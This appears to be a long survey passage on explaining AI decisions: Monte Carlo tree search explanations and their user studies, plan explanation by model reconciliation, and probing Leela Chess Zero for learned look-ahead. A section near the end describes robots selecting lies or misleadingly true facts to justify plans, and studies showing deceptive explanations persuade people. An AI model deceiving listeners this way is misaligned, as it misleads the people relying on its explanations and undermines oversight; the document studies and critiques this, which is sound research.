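A new search provides evidence about whether the choice was good, but its result cannot be the reason the program made that choice. If 5,000 further trials show that the queen capture loses, an accurate explanation is: "The program gave this move almost no attention. A later search found that it loses the exchange." Leaving out the first sentence would make the explanation a rationalisation, because it would present the later finding as the original reason. Baier and Kaisers also warn against judging decisions in hindsight. Even if the new search favours the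 user's move, ignoring that move may have been a sensible use of limited time.

### Summaries, and a test of what people like

A subtree summary covers all the branches below a move. Someone first lists outcomes that people understand, such as losing a certain piece, and a program then counts how often each one occurred in the trials below the move. In Breakthrough, Baier and Kaisers's program compares the recommended move with all the others by how often each piece gets captured and how often each piece wins the game.

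Such a summary can reveal a pattern that no single line would show, but it describes only what tends to follow each move. If the king stays safe in 80% of the trials after A and 50% of those after B, that difference is a justification for A drawn from the program's own data. It may not be why the program chose A, because the search may never have measured king safety.

Baier and Kaisers left tests with users to later work. Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023), in *Explainable Search*, ran a small one with SameGame, a puzzle in which the player removes groups of same-coloured blocks and larger groups score more. MCTS searched each of nine boards for 20 seconds and recommended a move. The researchers then used templates to produce nine types of explanation, which combined three sources of information with three scopes. Twenty-two people, of whom 18 were experts in AI and 17 were new to the game,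 rated each type from 1 to 5. Their average ratings for usefulness were:

| Scope | Search statistics | Features of the board | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move alone | 2.05 | 3.59 | 2.95 |
| The move and its alternatives | 2.77 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| The line that follows | 2.59 | 3.91 | 3.55 |

Even a group made up mostly of AI experts found explanations based on search statistics much less useful than those based on features of the board, such as the size of the remaining groups. A typical statistical explanation was that a move had the highest maximum score, 1,481, and that the algorithm had evaluated it 3,307,849 times. Comparing the move with its alternatives also seemed to help. The smaller differences are uncertain because each type of explanation appeared with only one board, and some boards may have been easier to explain.

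The researchers also included a deceptive explanation, which gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for a rejected one. It scored 3.55 for being understandable and 3.45 for usefulness, higher on usefulness than four of the nine genuine types, so a good rating is not evidence that an explanation is true. Sironi and colleagues suspect that the deceptive explanation's length made it look thorough and distracted people from checking it against the board.

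### Turning questions into logical checks

People who schedule buses may care more about whether a passenger will arrive on time than about the sequence of moves the search expects. An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, address such questions for paratransit, a bus service on which passengers book individual trips. MCTS assigns each new request to a vehicle, and a dispatcher can ask about the assignment by filling in a template.

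The system translates each question into computation tree logic, a language for statements about branching futures. "Will the passenger arrive on time?" becomes

AG (t_est ≤ t_d + t_a),

where t_est is the estimated drop-off time, t_d the time the passenger requested and t_a the delay that the rules allow. A means "on every branch" and G means "at every point from now on". (E would mean "on at least one branch", and F "at some point".) The system checks the formula against the situations in the tree and records how badly each one breaks it. For "Why not the other vehicle?", it checks hard limits first, such as the number of seats, and then punctuality. If the tree contains too little about the other vehicle, the system runs more search from that branch.

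From one sample answer, the dispatcher learns that the search simulated about 150 possible futures. The suggested vehicle misses the requested drop-off time in about 10% of cases, with delays averaging 23 minutes and ranging from 19 to 27. In another sample answer, the system examined 74 new scenarios for an alternative vehicle but kept its first choice, partly because the passenger would arrive about 33 minutes early in 84% of those scenarios.

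The check is exact for the tree, but these answers are easy to misread. The 23 minutes is an average over the late cases only, though the wording could suggest that the passenger should expect to be 23 minutes late. The 10% is not the real-life chance of being late, because MCTS examines promising branches more than others. "Every branch" in the formula covers only the branches that the search built.

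An and colleagues tested the answers on 82 people, about 40% of whom knew nothing about MCTS. Each person saw five routing scenarios and rated three presentations: a map with any broken rules marked, a picture of the search tree with its scores, and the written answers. The written answers were rated highest on average for being understandable, satisfying and complete, and for helping people judge the planner's reliability. Even participants who knew MCTS preferred them to the tree picture. But only the written answers let people choose their own questions, which may account for part of the advantage. Most participants were new to paratransit, and the study did not measure whether anyone became better at spotting a bad assignment.

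### Results that the search has proved

Some versions of MCTS can replace an estimate with a proof. Score-bounded search keeps two numbers for each position, the worst and the best result still possible. They start at −1 and +1 and move closer together as the search reaches finished games. Once they meet, the result is certain, regardless of the average result of the trials.

Kowalski and colleagues use this and other additions to explain moves in Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games. In one Breakthrough position, the chosen move averaged 0.46 over 204 trials, close to another move's 0.39, but the search had proved that the chosen move would win in two turns. That proof settled the choice, and "This move wins by force" is a much better explanation than a small difference between averages. This kind of explanation is only available when the search can reach the end of the game, which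 rules out most middlegames in chess and nearly all bus schedules.

Another addition, GRAVE, also uses results from games in which the search or a simulation played the move later. Using such statistics to choose a move makes the choice harder to explain. In a position from Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the program had 221 moves available and chose one with an estimated 54.9% chance of winning. According to the generated text, 95 other moves had higher estimates, but the program passed over them because their GRAVE scores were slightly worse. The text also describes 89 moves as a "highly likely win", even though it describes the position as balanced.

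The visit counts probably explain that contradiction. The chosen move took 1,111 of the 4,671 trials, which left about 16 for each of the others. One of these had an estimate of 100%, which may reflect only a few lucky trials. Printing the number of visits beside every percentage would have warned the reader. Kowalski and colleagues present these explanations as a proof of concept and did not test them on users.

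### Letting a language model answer

Templates handle only the questions their designers expected. Language models accept questions in any wording and can turn tree data into ordinary prose, but they may add claims that the tree does not support. Researchers have tried two designs that differ in how tightly they constrain the model.

In the more restricted approach, the model translates a question into a logical check, ordinary software runs the check on the tree, and the model writes up the result. An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, built such a system for paratransit that handles 26 types of question about particular decisions. They wrote 620 questions with reference answers and automatically measured how well the system's answers agreed with the facts in them. Meta's Llama 3.1 alone scored 26% on a first attempt, and 68% as part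 of the system. The best first-attempt score, with an OpenAI model, was 72%. The checks clearly helped, but many answers still failed, and agreement with a reference paragraph is only a rough guide to whether an answer matches the tree. *LogiEx* (2026) adds "what if" questions that start new searches, and reports that practitioners preferred its explanations to the alternatives.

Someone still has to write the logic and variables for each new task. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model more freedom in order to avoid this work. The system saves each position's visits, values and possible outcomes, and the language model identifies which position and action a question is about. If the tree holds too little evidence, the system runs more trials from that point before the model writes its answer. Hand-written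 rules determine when to search further, so the model does not have to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

Lu and colleagues tried this on FrozenLake, a small grid game in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. They prepared 21 questions, each with a saved tree. The model, Llama 3.3, correctly identified the question type in 18 cases and the position in 20, but the action in only 15. The rules were correct in all 21 cases about whether the tree held enough evidence. Fifteen of the final answers passed every check for required content, such as the chosen action and its risk. These checks tested only whether the content was present, so an answer could pass with a wrong explanation.

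The researchers' published sample answer shows how this can happen. It explains why the agent moved left instead of down by citing a "high" risk of 34.1% for moving down. A few lines later, it gives that risk as 78.4%. The risk of moving left is 58.4%, so if the first figure is right, the agent chose the more dangerous move. The answer also leaves out the fourth direction. Lu and colleagues mention the missing direction and the length of the answer, but not the conflicting figures. Software could catch such errors by comparing every number in an answer with the saved tree, or avoid them by inserting the numbers itself.

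A language model is also a poor substitute for missing evidence. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) described seven small tasks to three freely downloadable models without giving them a search tree. They asked the models for facts that explanations depend on, such as which action is best or whether a position is hopeless, and compared the answers with exact calculations. The models were right in 85%, 70% and 43% of cases, while random answers scored 51%. The researchers picked hard cases, which lowered the smallest model's score most. But on the hard cases from Frozen Lake, a task with a grid of 16 squares, even the strongest model named a best action only 55% of the time. Gross and Spieker did not test leading commercial models, which may do better.

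"Why not?" questions are also risky because they assume that the alternative is worse. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) observes that language models tend to accept such assumptions. In its example, a student asks why a degree plan does not put a programming course in semester 3, which would be equally good. The correct answer is that nothing rules it out, but an unaided model may invent an objection. "Why not B?" in the example of 1,000 trials could lead to the same mistake. A safer system would first test whether the difference between A and B is meaningful, and let the model name a disadvantage only if it is.

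### The values at the edge of the tree

Every average in a tree comes from the evaluations at its outer positions. If the program plays its trials to the end of the game, these evaluations are actual results, though the games are often badly played. If a neural network supplies the evaluations, the tree shows that A leads to positions rated at 0.80, but not why the network rates them so highly.

An explainer can at least find out how much A's lead over B depends on those ratings. Suppose that 200 of A's 700 trials end in positions with an exposed enemy king, and the network rates them all at 0.80. Replacing 0.80 with 0.50 lowers A's mean from 0.56 to about 0.47, which is below B's 0.52. So A's lead depends on how the network rates positions with an exposed enemy king. A full test would repeat the search with the new ratings, because they would change which moves the search tries.

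Baier and Kaisers argue that explanations of such programs must eventually cover both the search and the network. The network may even carry out learned look-ahead of its own, which the saved tree does not record.

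## Explaining a plan to someone who sees the task differently

A planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions, such as a delivery route or a factory's schedule for the day, that leads to a goal. Most planners search, so an explainer could show part of the search record, such as the statistics that MCTS stores in its tree. But a planner also works from a written description of its task, and people who object to a plan are often unaware of something in that description. Telling them that fact may answer their question without any mention of the search.

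### What the planner works from

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions, which together form the planner's model of the task. The initial state lists the facts that hold at the start, and the goal lists the facts that must hold at the end. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. It is optimal if no other plan has a lower total cost.

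Suppose a hospital robot must take medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. The route through the north corridor takes 6 units of effort, the basement 10 and the courtyard 12. Today, rubble from building work blocks the corridor, and clearing it would take another 9. Someone has also locked the courtyard door. The robot goes through the basement, and a nurse who doesn't know about either obstacle asks why it isn't using the corridor.

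Many planners pick actions with a heuristic that estimates the remaining distance to the goal. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, argue that these estimates do not help a user, and that "because it got me closer to the goal" merely states the obvious. In their view, people who ask for an explanation want a piece of knowledge that they think the system has and they lack. They list six questions that a planner should be able to answer:

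| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | A later action that this one makes possible |
| Why didn't you do something else? | A flaw in the best plan that includes the alternative, or evidence that it is no better |
| Why is your plan cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine? | Both plans, measured in the same way |
| Why can't you do that? | A precondition that fails, or the reason no plan exists |
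| Why do I need to replan now? | A fact that the plan relied on and that has changed |
| Why don't I need to replan now? | The reason an unexpected event leaves the plan intact |

Even the first question can be hard to answer by looking at the plan. In one electricity network, a planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare for the evening peak, when demand would be too high for anyone to rearrange the network.

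For the second question, Fox and colleagues propose following the plan up to the point where the person would act differently, inserting the person's action and planning again from there. The planner may then undo that action. For example, if the nurse insists that the robot enter the corridor, the new plan may be to turn round and take the basement. Forbidding a return to the same state helps, but the new plan may still rejoin the old one later, in which case the explainer can compare the costs of the two plans between where they split and where they rejoin. A user who cares about total cost may also have found a better plan than the planner did, because several planners of the time could minimise a plan's duration but almost none could minimise its total cost.

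*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) sorts explanations by whether they concern the algorithm, the model or the plan. An explanation of the algorithm shows a programmer which options the planner examined and in what order. A summary of the plan helps when the plan has hundreds of steps. The nurse needs a fact from the model, namely that rubble blocks the corridor.

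This fact justifies the route. If the planner reliably finds the best plan, the fact also helps explain how it chose the route, because the nurse can infer that the robot would have used the corridor if it had been clear. A planner that stops at the first workable plan might have chosen the basement anyway. As with the king-safety weight in a chess program, deleting the rubble and planning again would show whether it made a difference.

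### The smallest correction that settles the question

Model reconciliation means explaining a plan by correcting the listener's picture of the task until the plan looks best to them too. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define it using two models: R, which the robot plans with, and H, the listener's idea of R. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, or infinity if π does not reach the goal there, and let C*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The robot's plan is optimal in its own model, so C(π, R) = C*(R). An explanation is a set of corrections E, each of which brings H into line with R on one point. It is complete if

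C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E),

which means that the listener, after accepting the corrections, can find no cheaper plan. The minimal explanation is the smallest complete one. For the nurse there are two possible corrections, which give four cases:

| What the nurse learns | Corridor | Basement | Courtyard | Is the basement cheapest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 10 | 12 | No |
| The courtyard door is locked | 6 | 10 | No route | No |
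| Rubble blocks the corridor | 15 | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| Both facts | 15 | 10 | No route | Yes |

The minimal explanation is "rubble blocks the corridor". The door really is locked, but the courtyard route was never better than the basement route, so mentioning the lock would only give the nurse more to take in.

Corrections can also concern what actions do. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that topples over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. A user who doesn't know this sees no point in the tucking. The user's model differs from the robot's in three places, but it is enough to tell the user that moving requires a tucked arm.

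To find the minimal explanation, the program searches through models instead of plans. It starts with H, makes one correction at a time, and checks after each one whether π has become optimal. It tries smaller sets of corrections before larger ones, so the first success is a minimal explanation. This can be slow, because every check requires solving a planning problem. If the models have n differences, there are 2^n possible sets of corrections, which is over a million for 20 differences. To save time, the program begins with corrections that affect either the robot's plan or the plan that currently looks best to the listener. In the hospital, those plans are the basement and corridor routes, so the program tries the correction about the rubble before the one about the courtyard door.

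This search is worthwhile because two simpler methods have drawbacks. Listing every difference between the models always gives a complete explanation, but it may be very long. Listing only the differences that affect actions in the robot's plan usually gives a short explanation, but it can leave out the difference the person needs to know about. The nurse and the robot agree about the basement, so this method would give the nurse no explanation.

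A minimal explanation can also stop working when the listener learns more. Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, imagine a robot searching a damaged building, whose supervisor asks why it is taking a roundabout route to the swimming pool. The robot justifies the route by reporting rubble in two places. Later the supervisor discovers that a wall beside the pool has collapsed, which seems to open a shorter way in. That way is also blocked by rubble, but the robot's explanation didn't mention it. A different pair of facts would have justified the route both before and after the discovery. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no remaining difference between the robot's model and the listener's could overturn it. Someone who will work with a robot for months probably needs monotonic explanations.

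### Choosing the plan that people expect

In explicable planning, a robot chooses a plan that already makes sense to the listener instead of correcting them. The nurse expects the robot to use the corridor, so it clears the rubble and goes that way. If the nurse sees only the route, they have nothing to ask about. Avoiding a one-sentence explanation raises the plan cost of the delivery from 10 to 15.

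The less efficient plan may be worthwhile when people are too busy to listen to an explanation. But the nurse still believes the corridor is clear, and may send a patient that way. A plan can also match someone's expectations for the wrong reason, as when the robot has a different goal that happens to require the same route. A planner can balance the two approaches by choosing a somewhat less efficient plan that needs a shorter explanation.

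*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) compared these options in a simulated rescue mission where the robot's map of a building differed from its human commander's. Optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Balanced plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while fully explicable plans had a cost of 16 and needed none. The comparison is rough because the averages come from partly different sets of maps, but conforming to an outdated map clearly raised the plan's cost.

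### Tests with people

The same 2018 paper reports two experiments with model reconciliation. In the first, people played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's map. Twelve participants had to show that each plan worked and was optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Ten others also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the minimal ones the algorithm searches for. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some also compared the plan's cost with that of particular alternatives.

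In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They each saw 12 maps and had to decide whether the robot's plan was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. The people who asked for explanations overwhelmingly answered correctly.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Every group received explanations, and after a minimal explanation or a full list of differences the right answer was always "optimal", so participants could have answered correctly by simply trusting the robot. The results for explanations restricted to actions in the plan are more informative, because on a few maps these explanations did not prove that the plan was optimal, and participants generally noticed.

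### When nobody knows what the listener believes

The basic method needs an accurate copy of the listener's model, which a real robot rarely has. The robot can instead look for an explanation that works for several possible listeners. Suppose the nurse may believe that the courtyard route costs 8 instead of 12. If the robot mentioned only the rubble, the courtyard would then look like the best route, so a safe explanation needs a second correction, such as the locked door. Explanations tend to get longer when the robot has less information about its listener.

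Conversation can reduce the uncertainty. In *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024) assign a probability to each set of beliefs that a person might hold and update it after every argument. The nurse might believe in both obstacles, only the first, only the second, or neither, and each of these four possibilities starts at 25%. If the nurse then says, with 80% certainty, that the corridor is clear, the two possibilities consistent with that statement rise to 40% each and the other two fall to 10% each. When the program makes an argument, the size of the update depends on how much the person trusts it. Tang and colleagues report that participants' trust and satisfaction increased in their study, but people can be satisfied with a program that has misjudged their beliefs.

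*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) rejects modelling the recipient, on the grounds that nobody can verify an estimate of what that person believes. It proposes combining the available reports into one account of the task and recording where each piece of information came from. This avoids guessing what people believe, but leaves no way to choose the one fact that a particular person lacks.

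Another approach starts from the listener's question. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for a wheelchair with a robotic arm. When a user asks why the arm cannot do something, a language model compares the request with the robot's records. It checks whether they include this type of object, whether the action is in fact available, whether the robot has detected the object, and whether a precondition is missing. The system gives the first mismatch as the explanation.

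Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded episodes, running each three times. It was right about undetected objects every time, about missing preconditions 79% of the time, and about how to recover 78% of the time. Many of the errors came from obscure names in the robot's records, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet. Adding a short dictionary of these names raised accuracy on missing preconditions to 92%. The same language model did considerably worse without the robot's records, so it could not have reached these explanations by common sense alone. The researchers have not yet tested whether the explanations help users.

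Their system also lets the user correct the robot, for example by replying that the microwave is open. The original method does not allow this because it treats the robot's model as the truth. If workers cleared the rubble an hour ago and the robot has not detected the change, the nurse is right, and the robot's "correction" would give the nurse a false belief. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) formalizes reconciliation in a way that separates what is true from what the agent knows, so a user can correct the agent's model or suggest other actions.

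### Simpler models and impossible tasks

The robot's model may contain far more detail than a listener wants to hear about, such as battery levels, lift times and the weight of the load. An explanation by abstraction uses a simpler model that leaves such details out. Some of the methods that Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati review start with the listener's foil, the alternative plan they have in mind, and look for the simplest model that still rules it out. This is reliable if leaving out a detail can only remove restrictions. For example, a route that fails in a model where the battery never runs down will also fail with a real battery.

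Simplification can also help when no plan exists. The program can present a simpler version of the task that is still impossible and point out an intermediate goal that no plan can achieve. Or it can offer an "excuse", a small change to the initial facts that would make the task possible, such as "I could deliver this if someone unlocked the ward."

Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, extends such explanations to systems that combine separate steps with continuous quantities, such as the level of water in a tank. One method finds waypoints that every route to the goal must pass and checks whether the system can reach them. Sarwar also points out that no general procedure can decide whether such a task has a plan. A planner that finds no plan may have run out of time, so claiming that no plan exists requires a proof, which some planners can produce.

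Often a task is impossible only because the user wants too much. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) explain such cases using minimal conflicts, which are sets of goals that cannot all be met, although any smaller selection can. For example, a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to an evening match may have one conflict, between dinner and the match, and can resolve it by giving up either.

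Their experiment used a much harder family afternoon, with 19 goals and 224 conflicts. The 131 participants had 15 minutes to choose goals with the highest total value. About half picked questions from a menu and received answers built from templates, while the rest could ask a language model in their own words. In both cases, ordinary planning software worked out the conflicts. People rated the language model significantly more helpful, but their plans were hardly better, averaging 20.8 against 20.5 out of a possible 27. The language model didn't solve the main difficulty, which was finding a good combination of goals among so many conflicts.

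### When the facts are not the problem

After hearing about the rubble, the nurse only has to compare three numbers. Model reconciliation works well here because the only difficulty was one missing fact. Chakraborti and colleagues state in their 2017 paper that the method assumes the listener can plan as well as the planner, and will recognise the best plan once the listener's model is right.

Now suppose the robot has to visit 20 wards, and the nurse has the same map with the same route weights. There are about 2.4 quintillion possible orders. The nurse asks why the robot begins with the most distant ward. The two models already match, so the smallest set of corrections is empty and the method gives the nurse no explanation. Chess players face the same problem when they know the rules but cannot see why a program's move is best.

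The 2018 experiment offers slight evidence of this problem. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's plan was optimal on their own maps. The researchers attributed this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of working out the best route. The maps were small, and larger tasks would take more effort.

The 2020 survey treats limited reasoning as a separate problem from mistaken beliefs. The remedies include tracing how one action makes a later one possible, dividing the task with subgoals, and letting people test alternatives. The nurse could ask for a tour that starts with the nearest ward. If the planner's best such tour totals 83 and the original totals 80, the nurse can add up both and see the difference. This is a useful answer, but the nurse still has to trust that no tour starting with the nearest ward has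 a lower total.

Whether model reconciliation helps may therefore depend on whether a person who had all the relevant facts would see that the plan is best. If they would, the right fact may be all the explanation they need, but otherwise more facts may only give them more to read.

### Selecting facts to mislead

A method that finds the facts most likely to make a plan look good can also be used to deceive. Chakraborti and Kambhampati demonstrate this with the route to the swimming pool. The honest explanation takes two facts, because there is rubble in two places. One false statement would work just as well, either that there is no door between the robot and the pool or that rubble blocks the door. They call the first a lie of omission, because it denies something in the robot's model, and the second a lie of commission, because it invents something. The original method excludes both by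 requiring every correction to agree with the robot's model. Without that rule, the search for the shortest explanation will sometimes select a lie.

True statements can mislead too. Suppose the hospital has just opened a passage with a cost of 8 for the robot, and the nurse has not heard of it. A badly designed robot still takes the basement route, which has a cost of 10. If it reports only the rubble, the nurse will conclude that the basement is the best route. The original definition also excludes this case because it requires the plan to be optimal in the robot's own model, but the nurse cannot tell whether the plan meets that requirement.

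In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) asked 147 people about misleading a teammate in an imaginary rescue mission. Some judged a person who misled a human, some a robot that misled a human, and some a person who misled a robot. Opinions were sharply divided, although around 60% approved of giving a robot a short false explanation. When the teammate was human, approval disappeared if the teammate would later find out.

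Participants were much more accepting of a true explanation that had played no part in the planning, such as the fact that two halves of the building do not connect. Only 15% objected when one person gave it to another, and support was even higher when a robot gave it. Many people seem willing to accept a justification instead of an account of how the plan was made, at least in a thought experiment where the plan is known to be good.

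Chakraborti and Kambhampati respond to the worry about lying robots by saying that someone would have to program the lies deliberately. They make an exception for omissions in minimal explanations, which can leave a listener with false beliefs that the robot has detected but left uncorrected. They also doubt that deception for the good of the team would last. They compare robots with doctors, noting that support for deceiving patients has declined and that a surgeon lost a case in 2004 for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis. They conclude that designers should either avoid deception or get people's consent beforehand, and should expect it to affect trust even with consent. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* argues that whether lying is permissible in negotiation depends on whether one side has invited the other's trust. By that standard, lies would rarely be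 permissible in explanations, since a person who asks for an explanation is normally relying on it.

Listeners cannot be expected to catch the deception themselves. In an experiment with 589 people, *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* found that deceptive explanations of news headlines were more persuasive than honest ones, though less so when their logic was faulty. A lie produced by model reconciliation has no faulty logic to notice, because the plan would be best if the false fact were true. But an auditor with access to the planner can compare each correction with the robot's model, confirm that the plan is optimal in that model, and test whether any omitted fact would have changed the listener's mind.

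## Finding out whether a neural network searches internally

Monte Carlo tree search leaves a record of the positions it examined, and a planner works from a written description of its task. A neural network has neither, and nobody specified the steps it follows. Someone has to discover what those steps are before anyone can give a process account of the network's answer.

Much of this work uses Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Researchers can switch off its MCTS and play the move with the highest probability in the network's policy output. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network alone still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

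Two kinds of computation could produce such play. The network might combine a vast number of heuristics that use only the current position, such as "a knight that attacks two pieces at once is usually well placed". Or it might use learned look-ahead, working out future moves internally before it chooses the current one. If it also compared several lines of play this way, it would be searching.

### Four ways to look inside

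Leela's network processes a position in 15 layers. At each layer it holds a list of 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Each layer also has 24 components called attention heads, which copy information between squares. Information about a move tends to be stored in the activations of the squares that the move involves, so researchers know roughly where to look for it.

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. A linear probe scores each possible answer k as w_k · g, where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers have used probes to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it. A powerful probe may also work out the answer itself,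 so a fair test requires comparing it with the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights, or on the raw input.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on an original position and on a "corrupted" one that differs in some small detail. Then they run it on the original again, but replace one set of activations, such as those for square h4 in layer 10, with the set from the corrupted run. If the correct move's probability drops sharply, the network was relying on something stored there. If it barely changes, the network may also hold the same information elsewhere.

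Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero. A large effect shows that the answer depended on the component, but not what the component contributed. Many parts of a network worsen its performance when damaged, so researchers compare each ablation with others of similar or larger size.

The logit lens sends the activations from an intermediate layer straight to the output stage, skipping the layers in between. This shows which answer the network would give if it stopped at that layer, but not how it arrived at that answer or whether the later layers will keep it.

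Studies of Leela measure the effect of patching and ablation in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. A fall of 1.5 in log odds lowers that probability from 50% to 18%, or from 90% to 67%.

### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a smaller, weaker version did not, because simple heuristics were less likely to solve these. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

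If the network finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, the activations on h4 should matter, even though the knight's move does not involve that square. Patching confirmed this. In early layers the largest effect came from h6, where the researchers had altered the position. In middle layers it came from h4, and in late layers from g6, where the knight lands. Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among squares with no special role averaged only 0.55.

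One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, often copies information from the third move's target square (here h4) to the first move's (g6). Each head has 4,096 connections between squares. Setting just the connection between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together.

Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, so a "rook head" connects squares a rook could travel between. The researchers blocked information about the third move's consequences in the heads for the piece that makes that move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. A probe identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

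These results are hard to explain if the network uses only the first move's immediate features. The patching result is especially strong because the corruptions greatly changed Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's. However, Jenner and colleagues chose positions in which look-ahead was likely, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. They also followed only one line of play in each position, so they did not test whether the network compares lines.

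### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move is the player's fourth, after three replies by the opponent. Probes for it had low accuracy, but were more accurate than probes on a random network. So "seven moves ahead" is the furthest ahead that Cruz found traces of information, and the network may not calculate reliably that far.

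The head that Jenner and colleagues identified also seems to carry information back from the fifth and seventh moves. It responds to similar patterns of squares whether they occur early or late in a line. This suggests that the network reuses a general mechanism at different depths instead of having a separate rule for each.

Cruz also examined 609 positions with two good lines, where the network gave each line's first move a probability of about 50%. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. A program that compared the lines would behave this way, but so would one that scored them independently, because the probabilities must add up to 100% and lowering one move's score raises the probability of the others. The result is good evidence that the network represents future moves in both lines, but weaker evidence that it compares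 them before the output stage.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers similar evidence from a newer Leela network. It breaks the network's computation into thousands of "features", parts that respond to particular things such as the squares a rook defends. For each position, it compares the 100 features that most influenced each of the top two moves. On average, only 7% of the combined set was common to both moves. The figure was under 2% when the network strongly favoured one move and about 8% when it was undecided. The network seems to process rival moves mostly in parallel. That would be consistent with a search, but also with a collection of heuristics in which different patterns support different moves.

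### Puzzles that the network solves and then forgets

Even if a network looks ahead, its answer may not follow from what it found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025) showed this by adapting the logit lens to the same Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied. To check that the intermediate answers were meaningful, they had the layers play each other. Playing strength rose from a rating of 351 before the first layer to 2268 for the full network, with most of the late gains in the last few layers.

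In many puzzles, however, an intermediate layer had the correct solution and the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the selection rules of the earlier study, they collected 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones. For the forgotten set, they also required that the network assign a probability above 50% to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. This made it unlikely that an intermediate layer had the right first move only by chance.

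The researchers repeated the earlier tests to see whether look-ahead fails in these positions, and found that it works much as it does in solved puzzles. The third move's target square still has an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 again lowers the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. Probes predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one forgotten checkmate, cutting that connection reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so most of the small probability that remained in the output came from look-ahead.

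In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the correct move first just before its last processing step. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, but the network picks a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture, in 68.3%.

To find out what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues used features from an old version of Stockfish, such as king safety and threats. For each layer they calculated

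preference for c = Σ π(m) · Δc(m),

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move changes feature c. Suppose a layer gives 60% to a move that improves king safety by 0.2 pawns and 40% to one that reduces it by 0.5. Its preference for king safety is 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08. The researchers found that early and middle layers favour attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

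The researchers then tested whether this caution causes the forgetting. They used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a network's activations to strengthen or weaken some tendency. When they steered layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Random directions had a much smaller effect in a comparable test on general puzzles.

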